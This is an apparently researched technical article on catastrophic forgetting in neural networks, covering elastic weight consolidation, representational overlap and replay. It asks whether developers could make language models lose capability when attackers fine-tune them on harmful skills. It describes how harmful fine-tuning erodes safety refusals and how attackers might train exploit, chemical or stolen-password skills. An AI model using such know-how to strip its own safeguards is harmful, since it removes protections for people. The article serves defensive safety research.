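Computing the Fisher information requires only ordinary gradients, which are easy to compute even for large models. The Fisher information is also equivalent to the curvature of the loss near a minimum, so it can replace the Hessian in the penalty.

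EWC also has a Bayesian justification, which Aich (2021), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, works through step by step. Here training is a search for the most probable weights given all the data. If the data for tasks A and B are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid A,B)=\log p(B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid A)-\log p(B)$$

The term log p(B | θ) is the negative of the loss on the new task, B, and log p(B) does not depend on the weights, θ. All the information about task A is therefore in p(θ | A), the probability of each setting of the weights given task A's data.

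This distribution is too complicated to calculate for a neural network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centered on the old solution (a Laplace approximation). The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives the quadratic penalty. Each Fᵢ is a precision (one divided by the variance), so it measures how tightly the old data constrain that weight.

In the example, the standard deviation given the old data is about 0.3 for a and about 3.2 for b. Moving a to 0.5 is a surprising change, while moving b to 0.99 is well within the range consistent with the old data. The Bayesian derivation has no free constant for weighting one task against the other, but in practice researchers add one, λ, and tune it.

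### Experiments with EWC

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, a series of tasks built from the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, and the shuffle differs from task to task. The tasks are equally hard, but each needs a different solution.

With plain gradient descent, the network began to forget the first task as soon as it started learning the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting, but the network then couldn't learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the new tasks and remained good at the old ones, and its errors grew only modestly over a longer series of tasks.

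They also had a network learn ten Atari games, playing one for a long stretch before switching to another and sometimes returning to earlier ones. Scores for each game ran from zero (random play) to one (human level or better). With plain training, the total across all ten games stayed below one because the network could play only one game well at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. EWC was not solely responsible for this improvement, since the agents also had a system for recognizing the current game, a few parameters reserved for each game and a short-term store of recent play.

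In 2025 Loke, Quadri and colleagues repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. EWC again reduced forgetting more than plain training or an equal penalty on every weight did, and sometimes made the network slightly worse at learning later tasks. But the researchers could not fully match the original accuracy, and they wondered whether the first team had used training tricks its paper did not mention.

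They also found that the original rule for when to stop training limited how much forgetting the test could show. The rule ends training on a task once errors on all the tasks so far start to rise. In their runs, this usually happened after about two passes through the data, because the network had begun to forget. When they trained for ten passes on every task, EWC clearly beat plain training on permuted digits only for the first task. Its advantage was clearer on rotated digits, which were harder to remember.

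The basic result therefore seems sound, but permuted MNIST is an easy test.

### Weaknesses of the diagonal approximation

EWC treats each weight separately, but weights affect the loss in combination. Suppose the old loss in the example were 5(a − b)². Each weight would still have a curvature of 10, so EWC would estimate that moving to (0.5, 0.5) raises the old loss by 2.5. The old loss would not actually rise, because a and b change by the same amount. If the old loss were 5(a + b)², EWC's estimate would still be 2.5, but the actual increase would be 5.

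Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept some of these interactions by storing the curvature in blocks. Their network stayed above 90% accuracy over a sequence of 50 permuted MNIST tasks, substantially better than earlier methods.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem in their own method. They trained an agent on one Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. The agent coped better when the noise was concentrated on weights that the Fisher information rated as less important than when it was spread evenly across all weights, so the ratings were useful. Noise confined to weights rated as having no effect should then have been harmless, but it hurt the agent's play about as much as the noise concentrated on less important weights. Evidently, the agent needs some of the weights that the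 method rates as free to change.

Researchers also differ in how they compute the Fisher information. The definition uses answers drawn from the model's own probabilities, but many programs use only the correct answer from the training data, which gives the "empirical Fisher." The two can be very different for a confident model. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with 99% probability. For a weight that directly shifts the model's score for "yes," the true Fisher information is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which is also the curvature. The empirical Fisher is 0.01², or 0.0001.

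A larger λ cannot make up for this, because the values do not all shrink equally. A question on which the model is only 50% sure has a value of 0.25 under both definitions, so it counts 25 times as much as the confident answer in the true Fisher and 2,500 times as much in the empirical one. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies this as a general flaw, because examples that the model has learned well hardly count, although later training can still make the model forget them. Removing this weighting raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points on ImageNet-R, an image-recognition benchmark.

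*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a harder test. A network learned 50 kinds of image, then 50 more in groups of five, without seeing the old images again, and had to tell all 100 kinds apart at the end. With ordinary EWC, its final accuracy was 5.76%. When Liu and Chang reversed the sign of the model's scores while computing each weight's importance, confident correct answers produced large gradients, and final accuracy rose to 58.94%.

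The choice of method mattered less in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025). On a series of five simple image tasks, the network averaged 69.5% accuracy without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact Fisher. On an easier series, the five methods compared did about equally well, but some needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than others. In these tests, the network received a task label with each image, which makes forgetting easier to avoid.

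Kwapong used the EWC penalty to predict, from the first 20 steps of new training, which runs would forget the most. For well-learned tasks, the penalty's correlation with actual forgetting (1 would be a perfect ranking) was 0.59 to 0.84 when forgetting was fast, but only 0.33 to 0.58 when it was slow. A measure that combined the new task's gradient and curvature with the 20 main directions of the old task's curvature did better on slow forgetting, at 0.70 to 0.81.

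A developer who wants to know which weights a model's general capability depends on can get a usable first estimate from the Fisher information. However, this estimate can miss weights that matter in combination, and the empirical version largely discounts what the model has learned best.

### When forgetting is unavoidable

EWC works in the example because the model can learn the new task by changing b, which barely raises the old loss. If the developer could raise b's curvature to 10 as well, the least damaging solution would be (0.5, 0.5), with an old loss of 2.5, about 50 times the previous minimum. Neither EWC nor any other method that ends with a + b = 1 could achieve a lower old loss.

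This suggests that a self-destructing model can force forgetting only if every way of learning the new skill changes weights that general capability depends on. That condition is hard to meet. For example, if we add a third weight, c, with a curvature of 0.1, and the new task requires a + b + c = 1, the least possible damage falls back to 0.05, even though a and b are still steep.

Steepness in every direction may not be enough either. If the new task can spread its change over 1,000 weights, each with a curvature of 10, each weight has to move by only 0.001 and the total damage is 0.005. A large language model has billions of weights. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly argue that in high-dimensional networks, a new task is likely to move the weights in directions that miss the steepest ones, and forgetting tends to be small if many of the other directions are flat.

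Large models seem to have many flat directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions. The models' benchmark scores barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. But even a tiny movement in the worst direction the researchers could find destroyed every ability they tested.

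So directions that ruin a whole model already exist, but harmful fine-tuning doesn't have to follow them. When the same team trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for ten steps, its safety collapsed along the direction of that training, while its scores for general knowledge, math and coding held up.

A developer might not need to make the old loss steep in every direction. If the old loss is 5(a + b)², general capability is preserved when a + b stays at 0. If the new task requires a + b = 1, every solution raises the old loss to 5, however the change is divided between the two weights. In a real model, this would require harmful and ordinary skills to depend on the same internal features in conflicting ways, or a developer would have to train the gradients for the two kinds of skill to oppose each other.

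Raising the curvature in general would also have a downside for ordinary users. Watts and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model extra training to make it flatter, then compressed it by storing each weight in only 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. It lost 40% less benchmark performance than a version without the flattening. A model made deliberately steep would probably lose more performance when compressed.

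## Representational overlap: which tasks damage each other

Representational overlap is the degree to which two tasks use the same internal features of a network. A feature is anything the network computes on the way to its answer, such as whether an image contains fur or whether a sentence is a question. Two tasks that share no features should hardly interfere with each other. Sharing features doesn't always cause damage, since two nearly identical tasks can help each other. In several experiments, forgetting was worst between tasks that were only somewhat alike.

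### Why overlap can help or harm

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2021), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain this with a simplified network. It learns its features on the old task and then keeps them fixed. Its output is a weighted sum of the features, and training on the new task changes only the weights in that sum. One training step changes the output f for an old input x by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

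The sum runs over the new examples x′. To get the overlap Θ(x, x′), we multiply the features of x and x′ one by one and add up the products. The last factor is the pressure that the new example puts on the output, which is zero if the network already gets that example right. The output on the old example x therefore changes only if some new example overlaps with x and the network hasn't fully learned it yet.

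For example, suppose an old input has the features (1, 0), and the network correctly answers 1 using the weights (1, 0). We then train it on one new input with the features (c, √(1 − c²)), whose overlap with the old input is c, until it gets the new answer right. The old output is then wrong by c(1 − c) if the new answer is also 1, and by c(1 + c) if the new answer is −1.

| Overlap c | Old error if the new answer is 1 | Old error if the new answer is −1 |
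|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |

When the answers agree, the damage peaks at intermediate overlap. When they conflict, it keeps growing as the overlap increases.

This may partly explain why refusals are so fragile. A refusal and a harmful answer are opposite responses to the same request, so they probably share many features. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning data weakened a model's safeguards more when its representations resembled those of the safety training data, even if the new data was harmless. But harmful fine-tuning does not simply reverse safety training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in the weights of base, safety-trained and harmfully fine-tuned models. The overlap between the safety and harmful updates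 was not the strongest in any layer of any model.

### Measuring overlap

A common way to compare representations is centered kernel alignment (CKA). We feed the same inputs to two versions of a network and record one layer's activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, we compute

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

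where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two versions represent the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and scale.

Ramasesh and colleagues measure how much two tasks overlap by comparing one network's features on the two tasks' inputs. Their formula is similar to the one for comparing a layer before and after new training, which measures a related but different quantity, how much the layer changed. They also check whether the activations for the two tasks vary mostly along the same directions.

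A high CKA score does not guarantee that the network still works. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) gives the example of training that only shuffles the order of the features. CKA would still be 1 and no knowledge would be lost, but accuracy would collapse because the output layer would read the wrong features.

Another approach uses gradients. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, describe each input by the gradient of the network's output with respect to every weight. In very wide networks these gradients hardly change during training, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The network then behaves like the fixed-feature model, with one feature per weight. For a single new task, their bound is

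$$\text{forgetting}\;\le\;\sigma^2\,\cos^2\!\varphi\;\lVert M\tilde y\rVert^2$$

Forgetting here means the total squared change in the outputs on the old task. σ measures how strongly the old task's features vary along their main direction, and φ is the smallest angle between the spaces that the two tasks' features span. The residual ỹ is the new task's error before training starts, and M rescales it.

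Doan and colleagues conclude that forgetting increases as tasks align, which seems to contradict the idea that it peaks at intermediate similarity. The two are compatible because forgetting also depends on the residual, meaning how much of the new task the network still has to learn. Two nearly identical tasks have a small angle between them, but a network that has learned one already does well on the other, so it has little left to learn and forgets little.

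Their experiments support the role of overlap. On a series of 15 digit-recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated differently, a smaller overlap between the first and last tasks went with a smaller loss of accuracy on the first. Removing the main directions of the old tasks' gradient features from every update reduced average forgetting from 29.6 to 11.7 points on the rotated digits and from 22.7 to 5.4 points on a series of photo-sorting tasks. The theory fits the photo tasks better because the gradient features kept changing in the digit networks.

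*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to models that write text token by token. It implies that two models with the same safety score can regain lost safety training at different speeds, because earlier training can leave traces that the score doesn't measure.

### Which layers change

Ramasesh and colleagues trained several types of image network on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, and then on the other five. The layers near the input hardly changed during the second task, while those near the output changed a lot. Freezing the layers nearest the input made little difference to how well the networks learned the second task. Resetting those nearest the output to their earlier values restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task.

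Training on the second task changed the higher layers' existing representations as well as adding new features. Afterward, their representations of the first task's images were more similar to those of the second task's images than to the original representations. EWC reduced forgetting by keeping these layers more stable.

Language models show a similar but weaker pattern. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1 to 32 billion parameters before and after instruction training. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The team thinks forgetting occurs mainly in the top layers.

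But the layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones a model relies on most. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, question answering and translation. They then estimated which parts of each model its performance relied on, and found that the layers with the most important parts were mostly not the ones that had changed most. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports damage outside the final layers, in early attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) and in the middle of the network. A developer therefore can't count on an attacker's training to damage only the final layers, or to damage the layers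 that matter most.

The features may also outlast the behavior, as in spurious forgetting. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

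### The peak at intermediate similarity

Ramasesh and colleagues found that tasks people would call similar sometimes caused more forgetting than dissimilar ones and sometimes less. In one experiment, a network learned to classify photos of animals, artifacts or both, and then learned ten new classes of either animals or artifacts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost on its original classes.

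| First task | Second task | Loss on animals | Loss on artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | New animals | 8.9 | – |
| Animals | Artifacts | 18.3 | – |
| Artifacts | New artifacts | – | 28.8 |
| Artifacts | Animals | – | 37.2 |
| Both | New animals | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Both | New artifacts | 20.6 | 23.3 |

If the first task contained only animals or only artifacts, the network forgot less when the second task was of the same kind. If the first task contained both, the network forgot more of the kind that resembled the second task. The differences in the last two rows are no larger than the measurement uncertainty, but experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal.

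This happens because the similarity between tasks depends on what the network has learned to tell apart. A network trained only to sort animals has not learned to represent artifacts differently, so its representations for both possible second tasks are similar to those for the first. The artifact task is slightly less similar and does more damage. A network trained to sort both has learned to separate them, so further training on one causes less forgetting of the other.

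To test this, the researchers added a third category of miscellaneous photos to a first task with only two classes. The network then represented the second task's images less like the first task's, and it forgot less of the first task. This matters to a defender because training before the attack can change how much two tasks overlap.

They also varied similarity gradually by blending the second task's photos and labels with those of the first. Forgetting was worst when the first task made up about 10% to 20% of the blend. This is only rough evidence of a peak, since blending in photos from the first task also gives the network more training on that task.

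*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) avoided this problem by using artificial tasks. In the experiments, a student network learned to reproduce the outputs of one fixed teacher network, then those of another. Each teacher had one hidden unit, and the researchers could set the overlap between the two units' input weights anywhere from 0 to 1. The student had two hidden units, enough to learn both tasks perfectly. It also had a separate output layer for each task, so any forgetting came from changes in the shared features.

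Forgetting was again worst at intermediate overlap. With identical teachers, the student's error on the first task rose quickly after the switch but settled at a fairly low level. With unrelated teachers, the student forgot nothing at first and relatively little later. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can give each unrelated teacher its own hidden unit but has trouble separating two teachers that are partly alike.

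They then distinguished similar features from similar readouts. A readout is the way a network combines its features into an answer. Sorting digits into odd and even needs much the same features as sorting them into low and high, but a different readout. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same readout. For a given total similarity between two tasks, forgetting was worst when the tasks' features were about as similar as their readouts.

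The peak is not universal. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in a larger student, under both full fine-tuning and LoRA, but only when the switch to the second task came before the hidden units had specialized in particular features of the first. After specialization, forgetting fell steadily as similarity rose, so unrelated tasks did the most damage. LoRA reduced forgetting only before specialization. It limits how many directions an update can use but does not steer the update away from old features. In a deeper image network, the share of the LoRA update that fell on the parts most important for the old task was no lower than chance.

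*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that task similarity alone had no significant effect on forgetting. Its effect seemed to depend on how complex the tasks were.

### Evidence from large language models

Some of these findings hold in language models. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They trained each model on the questions it had answered wrongly and checked whether it forgot the ones it had answered correctly. Among the correctly answered questions whose gradients opposed those of the new data, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. On MMLU, the largest model forgot 36.0% of the strongly opposed questions and 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. Models forgot more of the strongly opposed questions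 in all 20 combinations of model and question set, although in one the difference was very small.

Yang and colleagues then sorted the weights by whether changing them during the new training would hurt or help the old answers. Usually, 50% to 75% of the weights fell in the harmful group. Freezing those weights nearly eliminated forgetting when all the old questions were available for the comparison, and the models learned at least as many new answers as they did without freezing. This is a problem for a defender, because even when two tasks clearly conflict, many weights can still be used to learn the new task without damaging the old one.

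Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task could worsen performance on another when both relied on many of the same parts of the model, especially if one task was to choose a label and the other was to write text. This fits the idea that tasks interfere when they share features but require different outputs.

Neither team varied the similarity of two tasks in controlled steps, so their results don't show whether forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity. Large models may also behave differently from the small networks in the earlier experiments. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites evidence that greater size reduces forgetting in pretrained models but not in models trained from scratch. According to *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), different language tasks typically have almost perpendicular representations after large-scale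 pretraining. However, that paper studies examples in a prompt rather than changes to the weights.

Conflicting gradients therefore probably cause forgetting in language models. The idea that forgetting peaks when tasks are moderately similar is only a plausible guess.

### Three kinds of harmful skill

An attacker might train a model to find security flaws in order to exploit them. This is almost the same skill as finding flaws in order to fix them, with mostly the same features and the same correct answers. The model therefore has little left to learn, so the training should do little damage to its general capability and might even improve its legitimate security work. The training would still damage the model's refusals, because their outputs conflict with the new ones. Exploiting flaws overlaps heavily with what the model can already do but doesn't conflict with it, so the developer would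 have to create a conflict between exploiting flaws and general capability. Because the two security skills are so similar, that conflict could easily also affect people who train the model to fix flaws.

Instructions for making a dangerous chemical are only loosely related to most of what a model does, though they draw on some ordinary chemistry. If interference peaks at intermediate similarity in language models too, this kind of skill should cause the most natural interference. But most of the damage would probably fall on neighboring skills such as chemistry, and an attacker might not mind that damage as long as the model could still write, reason and follow instructions. Learning the skill may also damage the safeguards. When Yan and colleagues trained models on math, the neurons that mattered most for safety changed more than others. Models forgot more safety when gains in math were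 more closely associated with losses in safety in these neurons. A developer could build on the existing overlap between the harmful skill and chemistry, but would have to extend it to general capability and make the harmful skill conflict with that capability.

A list of stolen passwords is unrelated to nearly everything else the model has learned. The fixed-feature model therefore predicts almost no interference, and the low forgetting that Yang and colleagues found for weakly opposed questions suggests the same. Marchetta and colleagues' results on specialized networks suggest the opposite, but the team warns against applying its numbers directly to large models. If the fixed-feature prediction is right, the developer would have to create nearly all of the overlap by making the model process the passwords with features that its general capability needs. The experiment with miscellaneous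 photos shows that earlier training can change overlap, but in that experiment broader training reduced it. Pretraining on a huge range of text probably also reduces overlap, because it teaches a model to tell many subjects apart. The developer would have to reverse some of that separation without losing the abilities that depend on it.

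## Replay: how a little old data prevents forgetting

EWC protects an old skill by estimating which weights it depends on. Replay mixes examples of the old task into the new training data, so the network keeps training on both tasks. It doesn't require estimating which weights matter, and it works better than EWC in most comparisons. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defense against forgetting.

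### Mixing old examples into new training

In the simplest version, the developer stores some old examples and uses them to fill a share p of each training batch. Training then minimizes

$$L_{mix}=(1-p)\,L_{new}+p\,L_{old}$$

The gradient is the same mixture of the two tasks' gradients. If we put it into the slope term from the earlier expansion, one step changes the old loss by about

$$-\eta\left[(1-p)\,g_{old}\cdot g_{new}+p\,\lVert g_{old}\rVert^2\right]$$

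The last part is a squared length, so it can't be negative and always pushes the old loss down. It is zero at the old solution and grows as the weights drift in a damaging direction.

In the earlier two-weight network, the new task requires a + b = 1. After one plain step, the gradient was (−0.8, −0.8) on the new task and (1, 0.01) on the old one. Another plain step would move both weights from 0.1 to 0.18. If half the batch is old data, the mixed gradient is about (0.1, −0.4), so a falls to 0.09 and b rises to 0.14. The network still makes progress on the new task, but through b, which hardly affects the old task.

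Even a 1% share is enough here. Training then ends at about (0.01, 0.99), the least damaging solution. The new task's gradient vanishes once a + b = 1, but the old task's gradient does not, so it keeps moving the weights along the line of solutions. Movement along the line is about 40 times slower than movement toward it, so training takes longer.

EWC does about as well in this example, but it relies on an estimate made at the old solution, while replay measures the old loss at the current weights. When the old loss is 5(a − b)², replay would allow the harmless move to (0.5, 0.5) that EWC resists.

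### Blocking updates that raise the old loss

Stored examples can also serve as a test that each update has to pass. This is the idea of gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Before each step, GEM computes the gradient g_k on the stored examples of every old task k. It then looks for an update direction g̃ that satisfies

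$$\tilde g\cdot g_k\ge 0\quad\text{for every old task }k$$

If the new task's gradient g already meets this condition, GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise it uses the closest gradient that does. With one old task, that is

$$\tilde g=g-\frac{g\cdot g_{old}}{\lVert g_{old}\rVert^2}\,g_{old}$$

In the example, this turns (−0.8, −0.8) into about (0.01, −0.79), so the step raises b and leaves a almost unchanged. The condition forbids increases in the old loss but allows decreases, so new training can still improve an old skill.

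Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 digit-recognition tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86% with GEM, 55% with EWC and 53% with plain training. A network trained on all the tasks shuffled together reached 83%. GEM's memory was large, though, with 5,120 stored examples that made up about a quarter of the training data. On a series of photo-sorting tasks, GEM's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 48.7% when the memory shrank from 5,120 examples to 200.

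GEM's condition guarantees protection only for small steps and only on the stored examples. At the old solution, the gradient of the old tasks' loss is zero, so GEM blocks nothing, and the first step can still increase that loss because of its curvature. GEM must also compute an extra gradient for every old task at every step. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) explains that A-GEM, a successor that needs less computation, checks only the average loss over the stored examples.

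### An early success in reinforcement learning

In the late 2010s, most research on forgetting in reinforcement learning tried to prevent it by protecting weights. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) showed in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* that replay could work better. They trained a network on three tasks in DMLab, a set of simulated 3D environments, one at a time in a repeating cycle. Their method, CLEAR, used equal parts new and stored experience, and penalized the network for departing from its earlier behavior on the stored half. The table gives the average reward over all of training.

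| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| All three tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| One task after another | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| One task after another, with CLEAR | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

One network trained on all three tasks at once did about as well as three separate networks, so the tasks did not conflict. The low scores in the third row therefore came from forgetting, and CLEAR prevented nearly all of it. A memory that kept only about one in 200 past experiences worked almost as well. The network also learned a fourth task equally well whether that task came early or late in the sequence. On a series of Atari games, CLEAR did significantly better than EWC.

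### How much old data a language model needs

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They mixed in between 0% and 5% of pretraining data and measured forgetting as the rise in the pretraining loss. A share of 1% prevented most of the forgetting and had little effect on how well the models learned the new text. The results fit the formula

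$$L_{pt}=L_{pt}^{0}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here L⁰_pt is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, D is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of replay. Bethune and colleagues fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For math problems B is about 9,100, so 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 92 times larger. The fitted constants imply that 1% replay divides the middle term by about 28 for math, 5 for computer code and 2 for Wikipedia. Replay helped most when the fine-tuning text was unlike the pretraining data, and such text also caused the most forgetting without replay.

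The percentage of replayed data in the input can understate its share of what the model learns to produce, however. In *Forget About It* (2025), a model learned to answer legal questions while replaying math problems that made up 1% of the input tokens. Because the legal answers were short, the math supplied about 11% of the tokens the model learned to produce. Raising the share from 1% to 10% of the input preserved about 1.3 more points in math but lowered the law score by about one point. The stored math took up only half a megabyte.

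Replay may even help with the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites experiments by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general data made learning up to 2.06 times as data-efficient.

A low pretraining loss doesn't guarantee that a model can still follow instructions or write code. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting on six benchmarks of such abilities. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five small tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. Qwen's training data is not public, so they replayed ordinary web text instead. In some runs they also penalized the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers on the new data.

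| Method | Points lost on benchmarks | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| With one web text per training example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With a weak KL penalty | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| With both | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Web text made up half of the training examples in the second row, yet about a third of the forgetting remained. That is much less impressive than the result with 1% of real pretraining data, perhaps because web text gives a model little practice in following instructions. Adding more web text hardly helped, and the models still lost 4.9 points with seven web texts per example.

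### Examples that the model generates itself

Few companies publish their training data, so anyone else who wants to use replay needs a substitute. An older method, deep generative replay, trains a second network to generate examples like the old ones. A language model can already generate text, so it can produce the replay examples itself.

*Forgetting in Language Models* tests replay using text sampled from a copy of the model, frozen before each new task. A model with two million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and modular addition in turn. It completely lost the earlier skills without replay, but kept all of them when its own samples were replayed. In a more realistic test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A KL penalty on self-generated text nearly eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge,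 and worked as well as the same penalty on another model's public pretraining data.

When the model learned to predict the public data word by word, instead of being trained with the KL penalty, it forgot more than it did with no replay at all. The public data was probably different enough from Llama's own to act as another new task, whereas the KL penalty only required the model's predictions to stay the same.

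Replaying self-generated examples can reduce forgetting, but it doesn't always work. Riemer and colleagues found that their examples were not varied enough to make a meaningful difference.

Replay has also worked on a much larger model. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write instructions like those it had probably seen in training. Three models, including GPT-4, then wrote and graded the answers. After training on a mix of 83% generated data and 17% medical questions, Llama averaged 39.21 on four general benchmarks, compared with 39.00 before. Replacing the generated data with each of eight public instruction datasets gave averages of 35.91 to 38.81. When Llama itself wrote a single, ungraded answer to each instruction, the average was 38.81, so most of the benefit didn't depend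 on the stronger models. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the medical questions alone, so it's hard to say how much forgetting there was to prevent.

### Replaying safety examples

Replay can also preserve refusals. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a hundred safety examples partly offset a hundred harmful ones. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which safety examples work best when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples, then had another model score the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

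With no safety examples, the average score was 2.37. Adding a hundred random ones lowered it to 1.84. Adding a hundred chosen ones, all refusals covering many kinds of harmful requests, lowered it to 1.39, which is 41% lower than with none. A hundred examples out of 20,000 is only 0.5%, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 0.05%.

Careful selection mattered less as the number of examples grew. With a thousand examples, random selection scored 0.57 and the best selection scored 0.47. Using more examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Pham and colleagues compared their models with one fine-tuned without safety examples, not with the original Llama, so some of the improvement may come from new safety training rather than from preserving the original safety training.

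### Replay compared with EWC

EWC needs old data only once, but it then has to store two numbers for every weight, which is two billion numbers for a model with a billion weights. Replay needs old data throughout the new training, but even a small amount can be useful, like the half megabyte of math problems.

How much computation replay adds depends on the share of old data. At 1% the increase is negligible, while one old example for every new one of the same length doubles the computation. The extra computation can still be worthwhile. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 560 million parameters and replay did about as well as one with a billion parameters and no replay. GEM needs more computation than simple mixing, but it was faster than EWC in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's test on permuted digits, where GEM took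 77 seconds, EWC 179 and plain training 11.

EWC is weaker than replay in most direct comparisons, though *From Weights to Features* (2026) reports that it removed about two thirds of the forgetting in language models. A newer method that also stores no examples retained more than EWC, scoring between replay with 2% old data and replay with 10%. EWC's record on safety is mixed. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), it reduced the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5 from 36.7% to 17.4%. On Llama-3.1 the difference was only four percentage points, and the paper's text contradicts its numbers on whether EWC raised or lowered the share.

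The KL penalty lies between the two methods. Riemer and colleagues show that, for small changes to the weights, it approximates EWC's penalty with the full Fisher information matrix instead of only the diagonal. It therefore accounts for weights that matter in combination, without computing or storing the matrix.

### When replay fails

Replay mainly protects the skills that the old examples exercise. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that a fixed share of replay reduced forgetting overall, but the kinds of text a model forgot most without replay were usually still the ones it forgot most with replay. When Bethune and colleagues reused a very small set of pretraining texts many times, the model began to memorize them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

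Forgetting sometimes occurs even when all the old data is kept. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), an agent learned four tasks in turn with an unlimited memory of past experience. In each of three runs, it kept at least 79% of its performance on three tasks but only 25% to 51% on the other, which was the same task every time.

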